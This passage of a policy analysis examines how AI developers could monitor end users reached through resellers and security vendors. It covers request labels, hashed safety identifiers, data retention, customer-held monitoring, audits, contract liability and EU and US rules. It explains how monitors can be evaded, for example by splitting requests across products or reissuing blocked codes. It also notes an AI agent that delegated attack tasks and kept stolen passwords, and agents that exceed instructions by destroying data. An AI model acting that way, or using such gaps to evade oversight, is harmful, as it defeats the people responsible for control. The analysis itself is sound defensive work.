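In November 2026 the FCC adopted rules requiring internet phone companies to make new national security certifications before they can get phone numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. It also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access, according to Mack's (2026) *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*.

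In March the FCC had considered limiting how many times companies can resell a number, as Mintz's *FCC proposes new numbering policies to combat illegal robocalls* describes. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association of smaller carriers and other competitors, replied that such limits would disrupt wholesale arrangements that help competition. The objection is reasonable, since honest companies resell numbers too, but each resale puts another company between the caller and anyone who has to vouch for the call.

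The most controversial proposal would make phone companies collect a name, physical address, government ID number and alternative phone number from new and renewing customers. Bode (2026), in *shaken/stir*, reports that 16 groups objected on privacy grounds. Someone hiding from a violent partner, for example, may have good reason to want a phone that nobody can link to them. Thorough checks on phone companies don't create this privacy problem, or at least create it for fewer people.

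### Text messages need registration first

American mobile carriers require a business to register in The Campaign Registry, a private database, before it sends texts such as appointment reminders from ordinary ten-digit numbers. The business registers once as a "brand", giving its legal name, tax number and contact details. It then registers each "campaign", describing the purpose of the messages, providing samples and explaining how recipients agreed to receive them.

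A dentist rarely deals with the carriers directly. She probably uses booking software whose maker buys messaging from a larger company that connects to the carriers. The software company has to register the dentist as the brand instead of sending her texts under its own name, and her details go up the chain to the carriers with the campaign. The carriers can then link each sending number to a business and a purpose, limit how many messages it sends, and block numbers that have no campaign.

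This mostly closes the gap that resellers create in phone calls. The carriers don't have to take a reseller's word that it knows its customers, because they have an entry for each one and a stated purpose to compare with the traffic. If a number registered for dental reminders starts sending links about unpaid road tolls, something is obviously wrong.

Registration has weaknesses too. A criminal can register a shell company and submit harmless samples, and a small charity has to fill in the same kind of forms as a large retailer. But registration is probably still a closer model for AI than caller authentication. A security vendor could register each customer and the work it wants done, and software could do most of the filing. Anthropic's published requirements for products don't include such registration.

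### An A, B or C for model requests

AI developers could also ask intermediaries to label each request. Suppose a label covered the end user's identity and their authority over the system or code involved. The three levels might look like this:

| Label | What the intermediary would assert | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It has identified the end user and verified their authority over the target | A hospital has proved to a testing vendor that it controls the website it wants to test |
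| B | It has identified the end user but hasn't verified their authority over the target | A vendor forwards a hospital analyst's question about a server |
| C | It can't identify the end user | A gateway forwards a request from another company's app |

The developer could consider adjusted safeguards only for requests labeled A and keep the ordinary ones for B and C. The label wouldn't need to name the hospital. Intermediaries could send it with the code that some of them already attach to tell end users apart.

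The main problem is that a prompt has no equivalent of a phone number. Some company issued every valid number from a known pool, so it is usually clear who may use it. A vendor can similarly check who controls a website, but not who controls a folder of source code. A request to write an exploit for a published flaw in React may have no target, because the exploit would work on any server that still has the flaw.

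If a request has no target, label A would have to be a claim about what the user intends to do. The vendor can't verify that, so it would be better not to allow label A for these requests. This would exclude much of the work for which defenders want adjusted safeguards, including malware analysis and general exploit development, and the label would mainly suit authorised tests of live systems.

Even there, label A could be correct when the vendor sends the request but no longer useful an hour later. A customer could prove that it controls one website, get a working exploit for it and use it on another site. A signature on a phone call covers only that call, but people can keep a model's answer and reuse it. The vendor can largely prevent this by running the test itself and returning only a list of findings, as in Anthropic's constrained products.

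Phone companies' experience also suggests that intermediaries would use label A too freely. Security vendors would be more tempted than phone companies, because label A could get the model to write an exploit instead of refusing, while level A helps calls get through. A developer would need to define what counts as verification, so that no vendor could rely on a form like Lingo's. It would also need to ask for the evidence behind a sample of A labels, and trust a vendor's labels less if the evidence was poor.

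If a request passes through several intermediaries, the one that deals directly with the end user should choose the label. The others should pass the label on unchanged, since a gateway can't know more about a hospital than the hospital's own vendor does. A vendor that can't get a clear answer from its reseller would have to use label C.

AI developers have some advantages over phone companies here. A phone company normally doesn't listen to calls, but a developer can often read the prompt and compare it with the label. If a request labelled as a test of a hospital's website contains a bank's address, the developer can block it. A developer also has far fewer signers to supervise. OpenAI's partner network has dozens of products, compared with the FCC's nearly 11,000 phone companies. And a developer can usually remove a vendor by ending its access, without waiting for a regulator or an industry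 body.

Tracing AI misuse would be harder than tracing scam calls. Someone who gets a scam call knows when it came and what number it displayed, so the traceback group has a place to start. The victim of a cyberattack usually has no such clue, so a trace would have to start with a request that the developer noticed. The developer could then ask the vendor where the request came from, and the vendor could ask its reseller, much as in a phone traceback. Contracts could require each of them to answer within 24 hours.

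## Monitoring end users across the chain

When a vendor resells or builds on a frontier AI model, the model's developer is the most likely to notice a suspicious request but often can't tell which end user sent it. The vendor knows who the user is but may not recognize the request as suspicious.

### What each party can see

Suppose a hospital analyst uses a vendor's security product to ask Claude how to bypass the login page of one brand of VPN (software that lets staff connect from home), and does this a few times a day for two weeks. Four organisations each see part of this.

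| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The prompts and answers, the vendor's account and perhaps a code for the analyst | The analyst's name, the hospital's contract, who owns the VPN |
| Vendor | The hospital's name, its contract and the analyst's login | What the analyst does in other vendors' products |
| Cloud platform | The vendor's account and, if the platform hosts the model, the traffic | Who the vendor's customers are |
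| Hospital | Which employee was logged in and what her job is | Whether other organisations have seen the same pattern |

Anthropic could recognise these requests as possible preparation for a break-in by comparing them with traffic from many other accounts. It couldn't tell whether the hospital had ordered a security test. The vendor may have the signed order on file, but probably nobody there reads the prompts, and a small software company may have no one who would recognise the pattern.

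If the vendor reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, Anthropic usually can't see the traffic, so any logs stay with the cloud company or the vendor. The Covered Models are the exception, and for them Anthropic's terms also require the customer to confirm to the cloud company that Anthropic may process the traffic.

### Codes for people the developer can't name

Safety identifiers fill part of the gap. These are stable codes that intermediaries attach to requests to tell end users apart. Under OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a vendor makes the code by hashing the user's name or email address. A hash function always turns the same input into the same string of characters, and the result is hard to reverse. The analyst's email address might become a string that starts "9f8e7d", and OpenAI would see that string on every request she made through the product. The vendor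 can send a session code instead for visitors who haven't logged in. The field replaces an older one called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*.

Anyone with a list of email addresses can identify a hashed address that is on the list by hashing each one and looking for a match. OpenAI could do this with the addresses of its ChatGPT users. A vendor can prevent this by adding a secret to the address before hashing it, or by sending a random code instead and keeping the record of which user it belongs to. But then only the vendor can identify the user, which recreates the dependence on an intermediary that hurt the banks behind Synapse.

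OpenAI recommends the codes but doesn't require them. They also don't carry over between its APIs or between sessions. A vendor that sends a code with its text requests has to send it again with image requests and each time it opens a voice session. If it doesn't, that part of the user's activity has no code.

The vendor also has to decide who counts as a user. OpenAI asks for one code per person, which lets it isolate one analyst at a hospital with 40. But the analysts then look like unrelated users, so OpenAI may miss a group of colleagues who share out the work. If the vendor gave the whole hospital one code, OpenAI could see the hospital's total usage but might block all 40 analysts for what one of them did.

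Gateways can pass the codes on to model suppliers. Vercel's gateway puts the code in the field each supplier uses, which is "safety_identifier" for OpenAI's models and "metadata.user_id" for Anthropic's, including when Amazon or another cloud company hosts them. If the first supplier is down and Vercel switches to another, it sends the same code with the request. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore hold the same code for the same person, and could match their records of that person if they compared lists.

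The codes that identify users can be shortened or dropped along the way. Vercel cuts codes off at 64 characters on one of its interfaces. If a vendor built longer codes with the customer's details first and the user's number last, the cut could remove the number and make several users look like one. Vercel also doesn't forward its standard code with requests for embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to compare texts. For those requests, it passes a separate user field to OpenAI's models and no user identifier to other suppliers' models.

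### Blocking one user or suspending a company

OpenAI uses the codes to target its penalties. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI describes responses that start mildly and become more severe. If a user might be breaking the rules, it may delay the answer while it runs extra checks, then withhold it if the checks go badly. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the code from its models.

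A whole organisation can also lose access. If its traffic repeatedly reaches a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts the organisation off from the model.

OpenAI has separate rules for its current cyber models. It rates GPT-5.6 Cyber "High" and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out what happens when suspicious activity passes a threshold:

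- If the organisation sends a separate code for each user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.
- If it sends no codes, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation.
- If the organisation has zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes when the answer has already begun to appear.

The suspensions seem to last seven days, since OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back sooner. OpenAI also warns that it is still calibrating the system, which may flag legitimate research.

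Suppose a vendor serves 500 hospitals and one analyst breaks the rules. With codes, one person loses the service for a week. Without them, 500 hospitals may lose it, perhaps in the middle of an attack. A vendor in that position has a strong commercial reason to send codes even though they're optional. (Ordinary approval for these models covers only a company's own security work, so for now the suspended user will usually be an employee. OpenAI doesn't publish whether its partners must send a code for each customer.)

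A mistaken block can be hard to reverse. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual code outside the cyber rules. If it blocks an innocent toxicologist, the vendor's practical remedy is to give her a new code. A dishonest vendor would do the same to help a guilty customer get around a block, and the two cases would look identical to OpenAI.

### What the codes can't show

The main weakness is that the intermediary issues the codes. It can give all its users one code, give one user a new code for every request, or quietly give a blocked user a new code. The developer may notice some of this, such as when an intermediary that pays for 200 seats sends 9,000 codes in a week, most of them only once. However, a legitimate free trial for visitors who haven't logged in would produce the same pattern.

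Users whose codes OpenAI has blocked can also get new ones themselves by signing up with another email address, so OpenAI tells vendors to make sure blocked users can't open new accounts. It also advises vendors to make users register and log in, perhaps through an existing Google or LinkedIn account, and says asking for a credit card or an ID card reduces the risk further. These checks are fairly light, and OpenAI only recommends them.

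Each vendor makes its own user codes, so the same person usually has a different code in each product, even if the vendors are honest and she never changes her email address. A detector that flags anyone who makes at least 20 suspicious requests in a week would therefore miss a person who makes 60 but spreads them evenly over four products, because each code would show only 15.

Lowering the limit to 15 would flag many more honest users. Suppose 10,000 honest security workers each make an average of eight suspicious-looking requests a week in one product, and the counts vary randomly, following a Poisson distribution. At a limit of 20, the detector flags two or three of them in a typical week. At 15, it flags about 170, and somebody has to review all those cases. The person with four products could also avoid the new limit by adding a fifth.

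Linking the codes works much better. If two of the products run on Claude and two on GPT, and each developer could tell that its two codes belonged to one person, each would count 30 and both would flag her. If each product runs on a different developer's model, linking codes within one company doesn't help, because every developer still sees only 15. These counts assume that the detector detects every suspicious request. If it detects half of them, the total across all four products is 30, and the two developers that linked their codes would each count about 15.

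Vendors could produce matching codes for the same user by agreeing to hash email addresses the same way. But any developer with a list of addresses could then identify the people behind the codes, so a neutral third party would have to hold a secret that goes into the hash. The codes still wouldn't match for anyone who signed up with a different address for each product.

### Keeping traffic long enough to compare it

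A code is useful only if someone keeps a record of what its owner did before. Under zero data retention, the older safety systems check each request separately, and a careful attacker can make each one look harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against about 50 organisations, one AI agent handed attack tasks to others and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

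Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5, though it expected customers to dislike the change. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the decision could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Its willingness to take that risk is a reason to believe that it thinks retention works, though it has published no figures on how many attacks retention has caught.

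OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. Eligible customers can get zero data retention instead, but OpenAI makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. A vendor with this arrangement takes over much of the monitoring, even if it has no staff who can do it.

Both developers have since built systems that compare requests over time without letting the developers' staff read them. Anthropic announced its system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in September and opened a public beta in November. The prompts and answers go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of them for attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login details. When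 they find a pattern, the customer gets a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's own staff investigate.

OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, works similarly but gives OpenAI more information. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide on a penalty. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to show OpenAI the content, for example to appeal. According to OpenAI's onboarding guide, a project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention generally has to use this system.

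| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers stay | Who may examine them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI's logs, normally up to 30 days | OpenAI's systems and staff |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Nowhere after the request, apart from images that may show child sexual abuse | OpenAI's systems, one request at a time |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | OpenAI's automated systems; the customer's staff |
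| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's storage, encrypted | OpenAI's automated systems; its staff only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's storage, for content its classifiers flag | OpenAI's systems and staff |
| Anthropic, verification programme | Anthropic's storage, by default | Anthropic's systems, and people who review flags |
| Anthropic, EFS | The customer's storage | Automated systems; the customer's staff |

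With written notice, OpenAI can impose Private Retention or Safety Retention for specific models on a customer that has zero data retention. It reserves Safety Retention for cases where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. A vendor that promises its own customers zero retention should therefore tell them that the promise depends on OpenAI.

In both new systems, the "customer" is the company that holds the account. This works well for a bank whose own staff use Claude, since the bank wants to know if an employee misbehaves or a thief has an employee's password. It works less well when a vendor holds the account and serves other companies. A flag about a hospital's analyst then goes to the vendor, which earns money from the hospital and may prefer to do nothing. If the vendor is a front for an attacker, the flag goes to the attacker.

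OpenAI partly guards against this by receiving the category and severity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes flags that go straight to the customer, but doesn't say what Anthropic learns. Anthropic is also working on support for third-party products whose customers are eligible for EFS. If that support let the hospital hold its own logs and receive its own flags, the warning would reach someone with a reason to act on it.

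Customer-held storage may also leave the four-product problem unsolved. If each of the four vendors stores its own traffic, a system that analyses one store at a time will count only 15 suspicious requests in each. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that serious misuse can spread across accounts. Neither announcement explains whether the new systems can compare traffic that different customers hold.

### Claude on Amazon, Google and Cursor

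By default, Anthropic's verification programme requires data retention and human review of automated flags. These two requirements work differently on each platform that offers Claude.

Human review was the obstacle on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic plans to solve this with EFS, which leaves review to the customer instead of Anthropic. The public beta already covers Bedrock, but Anthropic's help page still describes EFS as still to come, so it isn't clear whether companies in the beta can join the verification programme there yet. For Bedrock and the versions of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company also runs the safeguards, and all the data stays in its environment. If a person used Claude through both clouds, two operators would monitor her, and each would see only her activity on its own cloud.

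On Google's Agent Platform, a company in the programme has to opt in to sharing data with Anthropic. It accepts an Advanced AI Safety Addendum, then turns on sharing for each model in each location. An organisation that uses three Claude models in two regions has to change six settings in every project. This is tedious, but the customer can see exactly which traffic it has agreed to share.

Cursor can't apply its Privacy Mode to verified Claude models, which have the cyber safeguards turned off. According to a copy of Cursor's page that Tech Dev Notes saved in June, other models in the same conversation keep their normal privacy settings. But coding assistants usually send the earlier conversation with each new request. If a programmer discusses secret code with an ordinary model and then switches to a verified one, that code is probably sent too and becomes subject to retention. Teams can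 avoid this by starting a new conversation for security work.

### Other ways to watch the chain

Codes and retention both rely on what the developer can see of the traffic. Developers and vendors could also use several other methods, most of which make better use of what the vendor knows.

| Method | What it reveals | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor logs, with audits | Which customer made a request and who authorised the work | Storage, auditors and legal advice | Entries the vendor has falsified |
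| Misuse reports in both directions | Cases that one company has noticed | Staff who can answer them | Cases nobody noticed or a vendor prefers to hide |
| Signals shared between developers | One person's use of rival models | Privacy, legal risk and shared mistakes | People with a new identity for each product |
| Test purchases | How the vendor treats a stranger | A subscription and a few hours for each test | What existing customers do |
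| Signed records along the chain | Which companies handled or changed a request | Every company has to adopt the system | A false statement at the start |

Audits work best when the developer chooses what to inspect. If a vendor forwards 100,000 requests in a month and 20 belong to an attack, an auditor who picks 500 at random has about a 10% chance of finding even one of the 20. If the developer's detector has flagged 200 requests, including ten from the attack, an auditor who checks only those 200 will see all ten. For each request checked, the vendor has to produce the customer's name and the authorisation for the test. The developer also has its own count of the requests it served, so if a vendor deleted awkward entries, its log would contain fewer requests than the developer counted.

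Reporting misuse is less burdensome, and OpenAI already sends some reports to vendors. OpenAI's *Safety* describes a record called a "safety case", which gives the vendor the user's code and the type of notice (a warning or a deactivation). The vendor can look up the code and ask the customer for an explanation. OpenAI sends a different kind of alert when an AI agent seems to exceed its instructions, for example by moving or destroying data. Whether these alerts are available depends on how the vendor built its product, because the alert system doesn't cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's text interfaces. Other safety checks still apply to those requests.

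Fewer published rules cover reports from vendors to developers, but developers could extend OpenAI's 24-hour reporting rule for biology customers to every vendor that serves others. Vendors have a reason to stay silent, because by reporting they could lose a customer and draw attention to their own checks. A developer could weaken that reason by counting a prompt report in the vendor's favour. If there are several intermediaries, each would pass the developer's question to the next, as in a telephone traceback.

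Only shared signals between developers would catch a person who used four products on four developers' models. Developers could compare lists of blocked codes, stolen credentials or payment details without exchanging prompts or names. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies learn which entries their lists have in common without seeing the rest. A shared list would spread mistakes, as the card networks' lists of dropped merchants can. If one developer wrongly blocks a researcher, she may lose access to every leading model at once. Competitors who agree on whom to refuse may also draw scrutiny from competition authorities. It would be safer for a match to prompt a review than an automatic block.

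Test purchases can instead show whether the vendor checks anyone at all. A developer's staff could sign up under a thin cover story and ask the product for something it shouldn't provide. If the vendor lets through one in ten such customers, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. If it lets through one in 1,000, the chance is 2%. A small number of tests can therefore identify careless vendors but can't establish that a vendor is careful.

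Relay measurements show why a single test isn't enough. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests, some of the flags had changed. They also sent every request from the United States and saw only the responses. A service could have stored every conversation, or treated customers in other countries differently, without affecting their results. A vendor that recognised the developer's testers could behave well only for them.

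### Signatures over several hops

Cryptographers have a more ambitious answer, in which every company that handles a request leaves a signed record. Such a system could work like this for the hospital's request:

1. The vendor's software computes a hash of the request, adds the analyst's code and signs both.
2. A gateway that changes the request, for example by converting it to another format, adds a record of the change and signs the whole chain so far.
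3. The developer checks the signatures, answers, and signs a hash of both the answer and the request it received.
4. The vendor or the hospital checks that the developer answered the request they had sent, and that nobody altered the answer on its way back.

Researchers have developed several of these parts separately. Wu and colleagues describe signed responses, which tie details of how a model ran to a provider the customer trusts. They also describe attestation extensions, which can tie an answer to a request and record how intermediaries transformed the output. They stress that the protection depends on what the companies sign and which signers the customer trusts. AEGIS puts the forwarding software in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its operator can't read. The customer verifies the enclave before sending anything.

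Most of this research protects the customer from the intermediary, for example by helping a hospital confirm that its answer came from the model it paid for. The developer wants to know who asked the question. A vendor could use the same signatures to pass that information to the developer, but it could also sign a false statement about the analyst. Phone companies found the same limit with their own signatures.

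Signatures would still help after an incident. If a vendor signs the code it sends with every request, it can't later deny having sent the request or claim that the gateway changed the code. An auditor could then compare the signed code with the vendor's customer records. But the chain of signatures breaks wherever a company doesn't take part, and a gateway on a 5.5% fee has little money to spend on a system that mainly benefits the developer.

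### Privacy and trade secrets

Many customers object to this monitoring, often for good reasons. Customers told Anthropic that their rules tightly control who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. If they add a company that stores such data, they may have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts. In security work, prompts about unpatched flaws amount to a list of ways into the customer's network, so a month of them stored in one place would be a valuable target for attackers.

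Vendors also have valuable secrets to protect from the developer, including their customer lists and the instructions they write around each request. OpenAI offers its own security tool, the Codex Security plugin, so a company that sells code scanners has reason to worry about showing OpenAI which hospitals and banks are its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't train on business customers' data without permission, but that commitment alone wouldn't stop a sales team from using a customer list.

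The codes address the objection about customer lists fairly well. OpenAI can block user 4471 without learning that she works for a particular hospital. An outside firm can also check the names in an audit and tell the developer only whether the records were in order. The developer would learn a name only after serious misuse, perhaps from the kind of custodian who could have helped Synapse's banks.

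The objection to retention is harder to answer. Customer-held storage and automated review keep the developer's staff away from the content, but the monitoring software still has to read it. The customer has to trust that the software reports only what the developer says it reports. One remedy is remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the program it is running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that such systems can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. After an update, for example, customers have to decide again whether to trust the program.

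The trade-off is clearest in appeals. If OpenAI's staff can't read the flagged requests, an innocent customer has to hand over sensitive material to prove that the alert was wrong. A guilty customer can refuse and accept the suspension, in which case OpenAI never finds out what happened and has only a category and a severity to pass on to anyone who might be at risk.

The new systems also protect the account holder's privacy better than the end user's. When the vendor holds the account, the hospital's prompts are kept from Anthropic's reviewers, but the vendor's own staff can open the stored traffic and investigate the flags. Those staff may have less training and no legal duty of confidentiality beyond the contract. For a hospital, review by a few specialists at a developer might be less intrusive.

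It is probably fairest to make monitoring depend on what the customer can get from the model. A vendor that wants looser safeguards on exploit development is asking the developer to take a risk, and can reasonably accept data retention, codes for its users and human review of flags in return. A hospital that only wants its alerts explained can use a model with ordinary safeguards and zero data retention, such as Claude Opus 5.5 through Elastic, so that only the hospital's own logs contain its patients' records.

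## Who answers when an unscreened customer causes harm

Suppose a man who claims to run a clinic subscribes to a vendor's security product, and nobody checks that the clinic exists. He uses the product to write an exploit, breaks into a real hospital's network and causes $4 million in losses. He is to blame, but he may be abroad, broke or impossible to identify, so the hospital will want to know whether any company that supplied him is also responsible.

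A company can be responsible because it could have prevented the harm, because it promised to answer for it, or because it has to pay. It can be responsible in one of these ways without the others. The vendor could have looked up the clinic, and the developer could have noticed the requests or insisted on a narrower product. The vendor probably promised the developer that it would answer for its customers, but it promised the hospital nothing. The hospital pays first and recovers its money only from an insurer or by showing in court that a company that can pay is legally liable.

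### What vendors promise developers

OpenAI's addendum for approved cyber customers makes the customer responsible for everything that happens through its approved account, keys and user IDs. If a use breaks the addendum and a third party makes OpenAI pay for the result, the customer must indemnify OpenAI by covering the damages and legal fees. The addendum also removes the usual limits on the customer's liability. The only customers exempt from the indemnity are government bodies that can't legally agree to it.

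Removing the limits changes less than it seems to, because OpenAI's standard services agreement of May 2025 already excluded indemnities from its limit on liability. That agreement otherwise limited each side's total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. The addendum mainly removes the limit on the customer's liability for OpenAI's own losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach. OpenAI's liability to the customer remains limited.

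The standard agreement is broader than the addendum in one respect, because it makes the customer cover claims related to the applications it builds even if no one broke a rule. A vendor that did everything OpenAI asked might still have to pay if the hospital sued OpenAI over the vendor's product.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are similar, but keep more of the limits.

| | OpenAI's cyber addendum | Anthropic's commercial terms |
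|---|---|---|
| What the customer answers for | All use of its approved credentials | All activity under its account |
| Third-party claims it must cover | Those from uses that break the addendum | Those about its own or its users' prompts, or about forbidden uses |
| Limit on those claims | None | None |
| Limit on the developer's other losses | None | 12 months of fees, and no indirect losses |

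Suppose the vendor pays Anthropic $200,000 a year. If the hospital sues Anthropic over the false clinic's requests and wins $4 million, the vendor owes the full $4 million. If Anthropic instead spends $1 million investigating the breach, it can recover at most $200,000 from the vendor.

Anthropic gives up the indemnity to the extent that a claim arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of contract. These exceptions don't include ordinary carelessness, so if Anthropic had ignored 200 warnings about the clinic, the vendor's lawyers would have to argue that ignoring them broke the law or the contract.

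Vendors that serve customers through Anthropic's cyber programme must also accept a "Cyber Defender Partner Addendum" when they register a service or product. The addendum isn't in Anthropic's public list of terms, so a hospital can't look up whether its vendor has taken on more liability for security work. In October, Anthropic asked managed service applicants to confirm six security commitments. A named officer's signature shows who made these commitments for the company but doesn't by itself make that person liable.

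In return, the developers give vendors much narrower protection. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, the company covers API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions. Anthropic makes a similar promise. Neither promise covers a vendor against claims over a customer's attack on, for example, a hospital.

### How much the promises are worth

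An indemnity determines whether the vendor or the developer bears a loss that the developer would otherwise have to pay. It doesn't give the hospital a claim of its own. If nobody can tell which model the attacker used, the hospital can't sue the developer, and the indemnity doesn't apply.

The promise is also worth no more than the vendor can pay. A vendor with $250,000 and no insurance can promise to cover unlimited losses, but the developer will recover at most $250,000. For this reason, Visa set minimum equity requirements for acquirers that use payment facilitators. OpenAI's addendum sets no minimum for capital or insurance.

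Developers usually can't bring a contract claim against a vendor's end user. Under the April 2025 terms of xAI, which develops the Grok models, letting a customer serve end users creates no direct contract between xAI and those users, and the customer stays responsible for each of them. The false clinic likewise made its promises to the vendor. If the clinic had bought through a reseller, the vendor would have to claim from the reseller and the reseller from the clinic, and the claims would stop at the first company that was bankrupt or couldn't find its customer.

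Some responsibility is hard to transfer by contract. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues that firms can easily split up AI-supported work when the results are easy to verify and responsibility for them is easy to transfer to another firm. Otherwise, the firm that must defend the result does better to keep the evidence, review and sign-off. The argument is theoretical, with worked illustrations, but it fits customer checks well. A vendor can pay an outside firm to check that a clinic is a registered company. It should be more reluctant to let an outside firm decide whether a penetration test was properly authorised, because after an attack the vendor will have to show who approved the test and why.

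Hydari and Muzaffar also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when a company moves its rules into AI agent instructions that nobody owns, tests or keeps old versions of. A vendor might rely on one prompt instruction to test only websites the customer controls. If an engineer rewrote that instruction in March and the attack happened in April, the vendor may be unable to prove which rule was in force.

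### Losing the model

A developer can suspend a vendor without going to court. OpenAI can suspend or end cyber access in its "sole discretion" and without a refund. Anthropic may suspend some or all of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules. It must make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the cause is resolved, but it accepts no liability for losses from the suspension, so the vendor bears them even if Anthropic's reasonable suspicion was wrong.

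For a company whose product depends on one model, that loss can be much larger than its bill for the model. Suppose a vendor charges 500 hospitals $20,000 a year each. Refunding them for a seven-day outage would cost about $192,000. If one hospital in 20 then left, the vendor would lose another $500,000 a year. It might also owe damages for tests it had promised to finish that week.

The vendor can prepare to switch to another developer's model, but approval from the first developer doesn't carry over. Unless the second developer had also vetted the vendor, the replacement would run with ordinary safeguards. It could probably still explain alerts but might refuse to test exploits. Preparing a backup is worthwhile even for a vendor that trusts all its customers, because suspensions can happen for reasons other than misuse, as Anthropic's customers found during the export controls of June 2026.

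How severely suspension punishes a company depends more on how much the company needs the model than on how careless it was. Suspension could ruin a small vendor with one product, while an accounting firm would barely notice. A developer may also hesitate to suspend an intermediary it relies on. Anthropic earns so much through Amazon and Google that a threat to cut off either wouldn't be very credible.

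Narrower penalties avoid much of this. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI can ask the vendor to suspend an end user's account, and can suspend it itself only if the vendor doesn't act promptly. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a vendor's access to its cyber programme, which needn't end the vendor's access to the ordinary models. Restricting cyber access seems the fairest penalty for poor customer checks, since it removes the extra capability that made those checks necessary.

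### What EU law asks of each company

The EU's AI Act places duties on several companies in the chain, though its terms are confusing. As Reed and colleagues point out, the Act calls the developer a "provider" and the organisation that uses the system a "deployer". A vendor that builds a product on someone else's model is a "downstream provider", because it provides its own system.

| Name in the Act | In the example | Main duties |
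|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The model's developer | Document the model and inform companies that build on it |
| Downstream provider | The security vendor | Make its own system comply; if the system is high-risk, design it so that people can oversee it |
| Deployer | The vendor's customer | If the system is high-risk, assign human oversight, monitor its use and keep logs |

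Model providers' duties under the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026). Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining model providers on 2 August 2026.

Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to begin that day too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The delay probably matters little for security products, because the high-risk category covers uses such as safety components in critical infrastructure, but the Act's recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. The Act would then place few duties on the vendor in the example when it sells a scanner, or on its customer when using it.

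The Act does more to inform vendors than to inform developers. Reed and colleagues observe that companies in an AI supply chain often keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. The Act partly corrects this by making developers document their models and inform the companies that build on them. But a developer worried about unscreened customers needs information from those companies, and mostly has to get it through its contracts.

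The Act also doesn't settle who pays the hospital. That depends on other law, such as negligence. Reed and colleagues note that people aren't automatically liable for the failures of their agents or machines. Liability depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. A vendor that let strangers write their own prompts with looser safeguards would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable.

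### The US proposal to identify cloud customers

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (29 January 2024) deals with resellers more directly. It would require American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have to collect each customer's name, address, payment details and the IP addresses used to log in. They would also have to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a customer or has substantial control over it, and keep the records for two years after the account closes or was last used.

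American providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers ran the same kind of programme. An American reseller would have the duty itself, but could adopt its supplier's programme by agreement. Providers and foreign resellers would need procedures for when to refuse, restrict or close the account of a customer whose identity they couldn't establish.

The rule requiring customer checks was still only a proposal in March 2025. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025) traces it to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added checks on foreign customers who train large AI models. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in place. The government therefore kept its authority for the customer checks, but the part of the rule about training AI models lost the order it was based on.

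Even if the government adopted it, the rule might not cover the sale of model access. It defines a cloud product as computing on which customers can run software they choose, and a company that only sends prompts to Claude isn't doing that. The rule could still affect unauthorised relays, because they run on rented servers. A foreign relay operator who rents a server from an American company would have to identify himself to that company, but his customers might not have to identify themselves to anyone.

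Kelly and Saade doubt that identity checks at sign-up would reduce risk enough to justify their cost. They prefer an exemption in the proposal for providers that take other steps against abuse, and recommend that cloud companies form a consortium to detect it. Using federated learning, each company could train a shared detector on its own data and pass on only the resulting updates to the detector. Microsoft helped fund the work, and most of the working group came from cloud companies, which would have to pay for the identity checks. Still, their argument that a check at sign-up is weak evidence of later conduct applies equally to AI vendors.

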